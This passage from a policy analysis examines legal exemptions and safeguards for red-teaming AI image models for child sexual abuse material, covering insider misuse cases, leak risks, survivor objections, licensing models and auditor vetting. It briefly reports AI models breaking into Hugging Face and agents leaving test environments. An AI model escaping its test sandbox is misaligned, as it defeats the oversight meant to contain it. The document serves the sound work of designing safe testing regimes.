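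Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending prosecution of an AI provider in Germany. They cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used the internet service to access CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

None of the rules and proposals in the table clearly allows an independent auditor to generate CSAM without the cooperation of a developer or a public authority.

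| Jurisdiction and measure | Acts covered | Who is covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No exemption for generating CSAM in a test | Nobody | Position in November 2026 |
| Arkansas exception | Handling AI-generated images from good-faith testing with a developer | Interactive computer services | Law since 2025, with no effect on federal charges |
| US safe harbor by statute | Red teaming for CSAM | Possibly only a company's employees and contractors | Pfefferkorn's proposal |
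| US Justice Department letter | Red teaming for CSAM | Whoever the letter names | Pfefferkorn's proposal, and easy to withdraw |
| US PROACTIV AI Data Act | Screening training data | Developers | Introduced in 2025 |
| US SAFE AI Act | Outside checks on advanced models, with no criminal protection announced | Not specified | Outline published in November 2026 |
| EU directive | States may allow scientific uses | Each state decides | Adopted in 2011, new version proposed in 2024 |
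| EU Code of Practice | Testing and publishing, but only as protection from the developer | Independent evaluators who meet the conditions | Voluntary, published in 2025 |
| Germany, section 184b(5) | Obtaining or possessing CSAM, or giving it to a particular person | People doing state tasks, agreed tasks or professional duties | In force, but unclear for AI testing |

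## How could an exemption be abused, and what would limit the abuse?

The best-documented risk is misuse by people who already have lawful access. English courts have jailed police staff who copied sensitive images from the systems they worked on, including CSAM in one clear case. Offenders have also told police they downloaded CSAM for their jobs. There is less evidence about other risks because the UK's scheme for authorised testers is not yet operating and the Arkansas exception dates only from 2025.

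### Offenders who claim to be researchers

An exemption could give an offender an excuse for having images he wanted anyway. The US Department of Justice's *Former New York City Correction Department Investigator Sentenced to 10 Years* describes a man who tried a similar excuse. When agents searched Fernando Clarke's home in 2015, he said he was downloading abuse videos for his job as an investigator, but during the same search he admitted that he had no authority to do this for work. He had collected thousands of the videos over several years and knew that other people could download them from his computers. A jury later convicted him on seven counts.

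Clarke's excuse was easy to check, because his employer had either authorised the downloads or not. A general exemption for research would make a false claim harder to disprove. The accused could produce a test plan and perhaps a published article, and a court would have to decide whether the research was genuine, as a magistrate did over four days in the Atkins case.

A licensing scheme would offer most offenders little, because they can already run open models at home and few would want to give the authorities their names and let inspectors examine their computers. A list of authorised testers would also let police check within minutes whether someone who claims to be authorised is. For this to work, an authorisation must not cover images that the tester made before receiving it or kept outside the approved premises.

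A respectable job does not prove that an applicant is safe. The US Department of Justice's *Former University Postdoctoral Scholar Sentenced* describes a researcher whose phone contained more than 30 illegal videos. In *R -v- Christopher Dunn*, the sentencing judge, Bryan (2019), said that Greater Manchester Police had twice praised Dunn's work while he was secretly collecting abuse images. Dunn had no criminal record, so a check of past convictions would not have exposed him.

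### Insiders with lawful access

James Jordan worked for three years in a Cambridgeshire police unit that protects children from abuse. BBC News' *Peterborough detective in sex abuse unit jailed over images* (2023) reported that he viewed abuse videos in his force's files and copied images from the case of a girl he was investigating. He also downloaded sexual images of women from cases that were not his. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Investigating him and dealing with 28 victims cost £400,000.

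Police had Jordan in custody within 24 hours of someone raising a concern, according to CambsNews, but by then he had been downloading images for about 18 months. A testing scheme would therefore need checks that do not depend on a colleague noticing something odd.

Other cases involve people who misused their positions in different ways:

- Adam Taylor, an intelligence officer at the National Crime Agency, viewed and downloaded CSAM on work devices, although his job did not require access to it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Former National Crime Agency officer jailed over indecent images of children* (2024) adds that he had expressed an interest in specialising in child sexual exploitation. He had been downloading such material since 2012, two years before he joined the agency.
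- Darren Collins, a digital forensics specialist at Staffordshire Police, got round access restrictions and took home images of dead people, including murder victims. None of these images was CSAM, according to ITV News' *Staffordshire police worker jailed for illegally accessing images of bodies* (2022), but someone with his skills and access could have copied CSAM in the same way.
- James Land, a police community support officer who worked on cybercrime, had accessed images on his police laptop. His colleagues then found more than 1,500 abuse images and videos on his own devices, according to Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Derbyshire Cybercrimes PCSO jailed for 27 months for abuse images*.

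Jordan's is the clearest case of someone copying CSAM that his job allowed him to handle. Counting every police conviction as misuse of access would exaggerate the problem. Avon and Somerset Police's *Former officer jailed for indecent images offences* (2026) describes a constable who made and distributed abuse images, but it does not say he got them through work. The US Department of Justice's *Former State Police Forensic Analyst Pleads Guilty To Possession Of Child Pornography* does not say that the West Virginia police analyst it describes got the material through work either.

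Evidence about content moderators, who review what users post, is weaker. In Vice's *The Worst Things I've Seen as a WhatsApp Moderator*, a former moderator alleges that police had previously arrested a colleague for possessing CSAM. This is one person's unproven account and does not involve theft from work, but it raises the question of how the contractor vetted its staff.

### How common is insider misuse?

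A handful of convictions can prove that insider misuse happens, but they can't show how often, because they include only people who were caught. Calculating a rate would also require the number of people with access. Even that number would take work to establish in the UK, where the National Crime Agency and every territorial police force share control of the police database of abuse images, according to the government's *Child abuse image database (CAID)*.

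Even if 100 testers worked under a new scheme for five years and none offended, the true share of testers who would offend in that time could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

However rare misuse is, the risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose one in 500 testers would misuse their access at some point. A scheme with 20 testers would have about a 4% chance of including at least one such person, and a scheme with 500 would have a 63% chance. A government can therefore reduce the risk by authorising fewer people, even if it cannot identify the dangerous ones.

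### Leaks

A tester could leak the images, the requests that produced them or a specialised model. A leaked model could do the most damage, because anyone who has it can keep making new images. A leaked list of successful requests could help many offenders until the developer fixes the weakness. For an open model, a fix may be impossible.

Even a careful report can help offenders. Kale and colleagues point out that publishing details of a model's safeguards helps responsible users choose a safe model but also helps offenders find a vulnerable one. They warn that any scheme for vetted institutions would need rules to prevent leaks and misuse.

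However, offenders already exchange models and advice, so a leak may add little. Mai and colleagues distinguish between describing methods that are already widespread, which has little effect, and inventing a new attack, which could give offenders an ability they lacked. The strictest rules should therefore apply to anything new that testers create.

Automated testing adds another route for leaks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so a laboratory should not assume that an AI agent will stay inside a test environment just because someone told it to.

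### Companies that hide behind testing

A developer that found CSAM in its training data could claim that it had kept the files for testing. An exemption that covered all material held "for safety purposes" would make this excuse plausible and could reward a company for failing to clean its data. Uber misused a security programme to hide something embarrassing when it disguised an extortion payment as a bug bounty, though there is no comparable case involving CSAM tests.

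A company might also use a test result as a defence in court. Suppose it tries 300 requests and none produces an illegal image. If a girl later sues because a user made a sexual image from her photograph, the company could present the result as proof that it took reasonable care. But the test shows only that fewer than about 1% of similar requests succeed. If users made a million such requests a day, a rate just below 1% would produce almost 10,000 illegal images.

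Companies can fairly reply that they will not test if every result could be used against them. A legislature could meet that concern by shielding a company from liability for making the test images while keeping it liable for any harm its released model causes. The exemption could also exclude training data and forbid training a model on the test images without separate permission.

### Testers whose approval means little

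A tester who depends on developers for work has a reason to choose easy tests. Even an independent tester can give false reassurance by using outdated methods. Kale and colleagues warn that fixed sets of tests soon become outdated as offenders change tactics, and that scores on safety benchmarks may reflect how capable a model is rather than how safe it is. They also say assessments should be free from pressures such as product deadlines.

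Governments can have conflicts of interest too. The UK Government's memorandum on the testing defence says ministers could authorise someone in the Home Office or another department. Authorising the AI Security Institute makes sense because it has relevant expertise. But the government would then choose the tester, set the conditions and possibly check whether its own staff had followed them.

A second team could repeat some of the tests without knowing the first team's results. Inspectors could also use lawful material to check a tester's competence, for example by supplying a model with a known weakness and seeing whether the tester finds it. Reports should state how many requests the tester made and which kinds of misuse the tests did not cover, so that readers do not mistake a narrow test for a general approval.

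### Gradual widening

Governments may start by exempting a few testers and then extend the exemption to more people, purposes and offences. The UK's testing power grew before it became law. The UK Government acknowledges that the power to change its list of offences is a "Henry VIII" power, which lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament without a new Act.

The number of testers could grow even more easily. Ten authorised people could become 200 without a vote in Parliament, and the risk from insiders would grow with them.

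Some widening of an exemption is sensible, such as closing the gaps in the UK's list of offences. A legislature can allow such corrections and still limit the exemption's growth by giving it an expiry date, capping the number of authorised people and requiring ministers to publish how many there are.

### Objections on behalf of survivors

Mai and colleagues write that generating a new abusive image "is itself a revictimization". On this view, an image of a real child harms that child whatever the tester intended. The child cannot consent to it. The Sixth Circuit accepted a similar argument when it upheld damages against Dean Boland, even though the girls in his altered photographs did not know the images existed.

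The harm may still be smaller if nobody sees the image. In Dunn's case, Bryan said that altered images cause victims considerable distress because publication humiliates them and they know the images are public. A test image that a computer destroys within a second would not cause that kind of humiliation. But a survivor could reasonably object that someone had used her abuse again without asking her, and that she has only the laboratory's word that the image is gone.

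This objection is strongest for a model that an offender trained on pictures of a known victim, because running it could produce new images of her. Mai and colleagues raise the same concern about models trained to make intimate images of a particular person, and suggest examining the models' weights instead of running them. For general-purpose models, testers can avoid using photographs or names of real children, though a generated face could still resemble a real child's.

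Families may also object to organisations keeping the images at all. According to The Hill, a TikTok moderator told Forbes that parents did not know the company had saved recordings of their children's abuse. The moderation contractor said it did not use explicit child abuse videos in training, but declined to say how many people had access to such material.

Child-protection groups want strict rules but do not all oppose testing. After a senior police officer was convicted over a video her sister had sent her, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) stressed in *IWF warns possessing indecent images of children is 'always a crime'* that the law applies "no matter who you are". The IWF later welcomed the UK's defence for authorised testers. The two positions are compatible because a few named exceptions do not give everyone else permission.

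Kale and colleagues, some of whom work at Thorn, argue that inaction also harms people, since offenders will keep using models that nobody has properly tested. They recommend that developers ask survivors about revictimisation when deciding how thoroughly to clean training data. Lawmakers could do the same before approving a testing scheme, since published proposals seldom include survivors' views.

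### How the United States licenses research on restricted drugs

US law offers a model for letting researchers handle something that is otherwise illegal to possess. Schedule I of the Controlled Substances Act contains the most tightly restricted drugs, such as heroin and LSD. Scientists can study these drugs if they register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and can even make them if their approved research plan includes it. Under the Act and the DEA's regulations, the process works broadly as follows:

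1. The researcher submits a plan that describes her qualifications, the purpose of the study, the drug and quantity she needs, where she will work and how she will keep the drug secure.
2. The Department of Health and Human Services assesses her competence and the scientific merit of the plan. It consults the DEA about preventing theft.
3. The DEA registers her for a particular location, and she must renew the registration every year.
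4. She locks the drug away, records what she receives and uses, and counts her stock at least every two years. She must notify the DEA within one business day of discovering a theft or significant loss.
5. The DEA can inspect her premises and records, and can suspend or revoke her registration. It can suspend it immediately if there is an imminent danger to the public.

When researchers apply to study restricted drugs, a health department judges the science while the DEA, a law enforcement agency, deals with security. A similar division for AI testing could stop the police from rejecting a good study simply because they do not understand it. Applicants can also ask for a hearing if the DEA proposes to refuse them, which gives them some protection against an arbitrary decision.

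The drug rules would be less effective for images. If a researcher steals a gram of heroin, an inspector may notice that it is missing, but copying an image leaves the original in place. An inspector of an AI laboratory would therefore need to examine what people did on the computers as well as what is stored on them.

Licensing also takes time. Researchers have long complained about delays in Schedule I registration, and Congress simplified the process for some studies in 2025. A delay of several months would be worse for an AI auditor, because the developer might replace the model before she received permission.

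### Matching safeguards to risks

No single safeguard deals with every risk.

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Named persons | Offenders who invent a research purpose after arrest | Authorised people with no record who later offend |
| Protocol registered before the test | Unnecessary tests, and companies that relabel old files as test material | A dishonest aim behind a sound plan |
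| No depiction of real children | Harm to identifiable children | Generated faces that resemble a real child by chance |
| Isolated machines | Leaks over a network | Someone who photographs a screen or removes a drive |
| Automatic scoring without viewing | Trauma to staff, and testers who want to see the images | Mistakes by the scoring software |
| Immediate destruction | Leaks and private collections | Copies that someone made first, and results that nobody can recheck |
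| Tamper-evident logs | Insiders who hide what they did | Anything the computer did not record |
| Independent inspection | Captured testers and false records | Misconduct between visits, and inspectors who are too close to the testers |
| Penalties for breach | Deliberate rule-breaking | Harm already done, and offenders who expect to escape detection |

A tamper-evident log reveals changes to old entries. The computer calculates a cryptographic hash for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of the entries after it. An inspector who regularly receives the latest hash can detect the change even if the tester rewrites the whole log.

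Someone still has to review the log of files that testers open. The Crown Prosecution Service's *A former Detective Superintendent jailed for possession of extreme pornography* reports that an audit of police systems found Stuart Cheek had opened files without a policing purpose, which led to an additional charge. Regular checks might catch such behaviour earlier, for example by comparing each file a tester opens with the registered protocol.

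Automatic scoring protects staff from harm. In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), interviews with 11 moderators who had seen CSAM found symptoms consistent with repeated trauma, including intrusive thoughts. But if images are scored automatically and destroyed immediately, the results can be unreliable. Suppose 1,000 requests produce 1,000 images, ten of them illegal, and the software recognises 90% of the illegal images but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 59 images, nearly six times the true number.

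If a hotline had already measured the software's error rates, the tester could correct for them. The estimated share of images that are illegal is (*f* − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), where *f* is the share flagged. In this example, the estimate is about 1%, but chance alone could put it anywhere from zero to nearly 3%. A regulator would have to accept this uncertainty, require many more requests, or let a hotline check a sample before the images are destroyed.

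Penalties are the last resort. Punishment and deterrence are "always important elements" when police officers betray the public's trust, according to a judgment published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2022). In 2026, after Jordan's prison sentence, the Cambridgeshire Police and Crime Commissioner took away 65% of his pension, the maximum the law allows. Yet Taylor, who must have known the risk because he worked at an agency that investigates such crimes, kept offending for eight years. The fine that the UK is considering for testers who break safety conditions would probably deter careless organisations more than determined offenders.

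### A dishonest applicant under three designs

Suppose a man who collects abuse images starts a one-person AI safety consultancy. He has no criminal record and writes a competent plan to test five open image models for CSAM, but his real aim is to keep the images.

Under a general research defence, an offender posing as a researcher can start without asking anyone, and nobody checks his purpose unless the police find out. By then he may have made thousands of illegal images and shared some of them. At his trial, the prosecution could use private copies or messages to other offenders to show that he was lying. If he had been careful, his research plan might be enough to create doubt, especially if the law required the prosecution to disprove his claim.

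If auditors need advance authorisation, someone who plans to keep prohibited or dangerous material has to convince officials before he starts. They may refuse him because he works alone, or ask him to find a university partner. But if he joins a respected team, officials may approve him because his record is clean. Isolated computers and automatic destruction of the material would then make it harder for him to keep anything, and the logs might expose an attempt.

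Vetting would also wrongly reject some honest applicants. Suppose 100 people applied and two were dishonest. If vetting caught half of the dishonest applicants and rejected 10% of the honest ones, it would admit one dishonest applicant and turn away about ten honest researchers. Stricter vetting might catch the remaining dishonest applicant, but it would probably reject more honest researchers too.

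He gets the least if testing can take place only inside a government facility, because he submits his plan, government staff run the tests, and he receives only the scores. He might still learn which kinds of request work, unless the facility withholds those details. The main insider danger would then be the facility's own staff, who could misuse their access as Jordan did. One serious breach could also affect every test in the country, because all the material would be in one place.

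### An honest auditor whom nobody wants

If the same plan came from a university researcher who had embarrassed several developers and criticised the government's AI policy, each design could exclude her in a different way.

The general defence gives no official the power to refuse an academic auditor permission, but her university's lawyers might refuse it because she would risk arrest and trial. A developer that disliked her work could trigger a police investigation by reporting her.

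If auditors needed authorisation in advance, a minister could refuse an auditor's application by saying that another organisation already meets the need for testing. Officials could also leave the application unanswered until the model was obsolete. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions, written reasons and an appeal to an independent body would make both abuses harder. The appeal would need to be quick, since winning after a year would not help the auditor if the model had already been replaced.

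At a government facility, an auditor would depend on officials for computer time and for permission to publish. They might give priority to a developer's own tests, or avoid testing a model that the government uses. To reduce this risk, the facility could reserve part of its capacity for outside proposals and let an independent panel choose among them. The auditor would also need a guarantee that she could publish her results, even if they embarrassed the government or the developer, as long as she left out the prompts and images.
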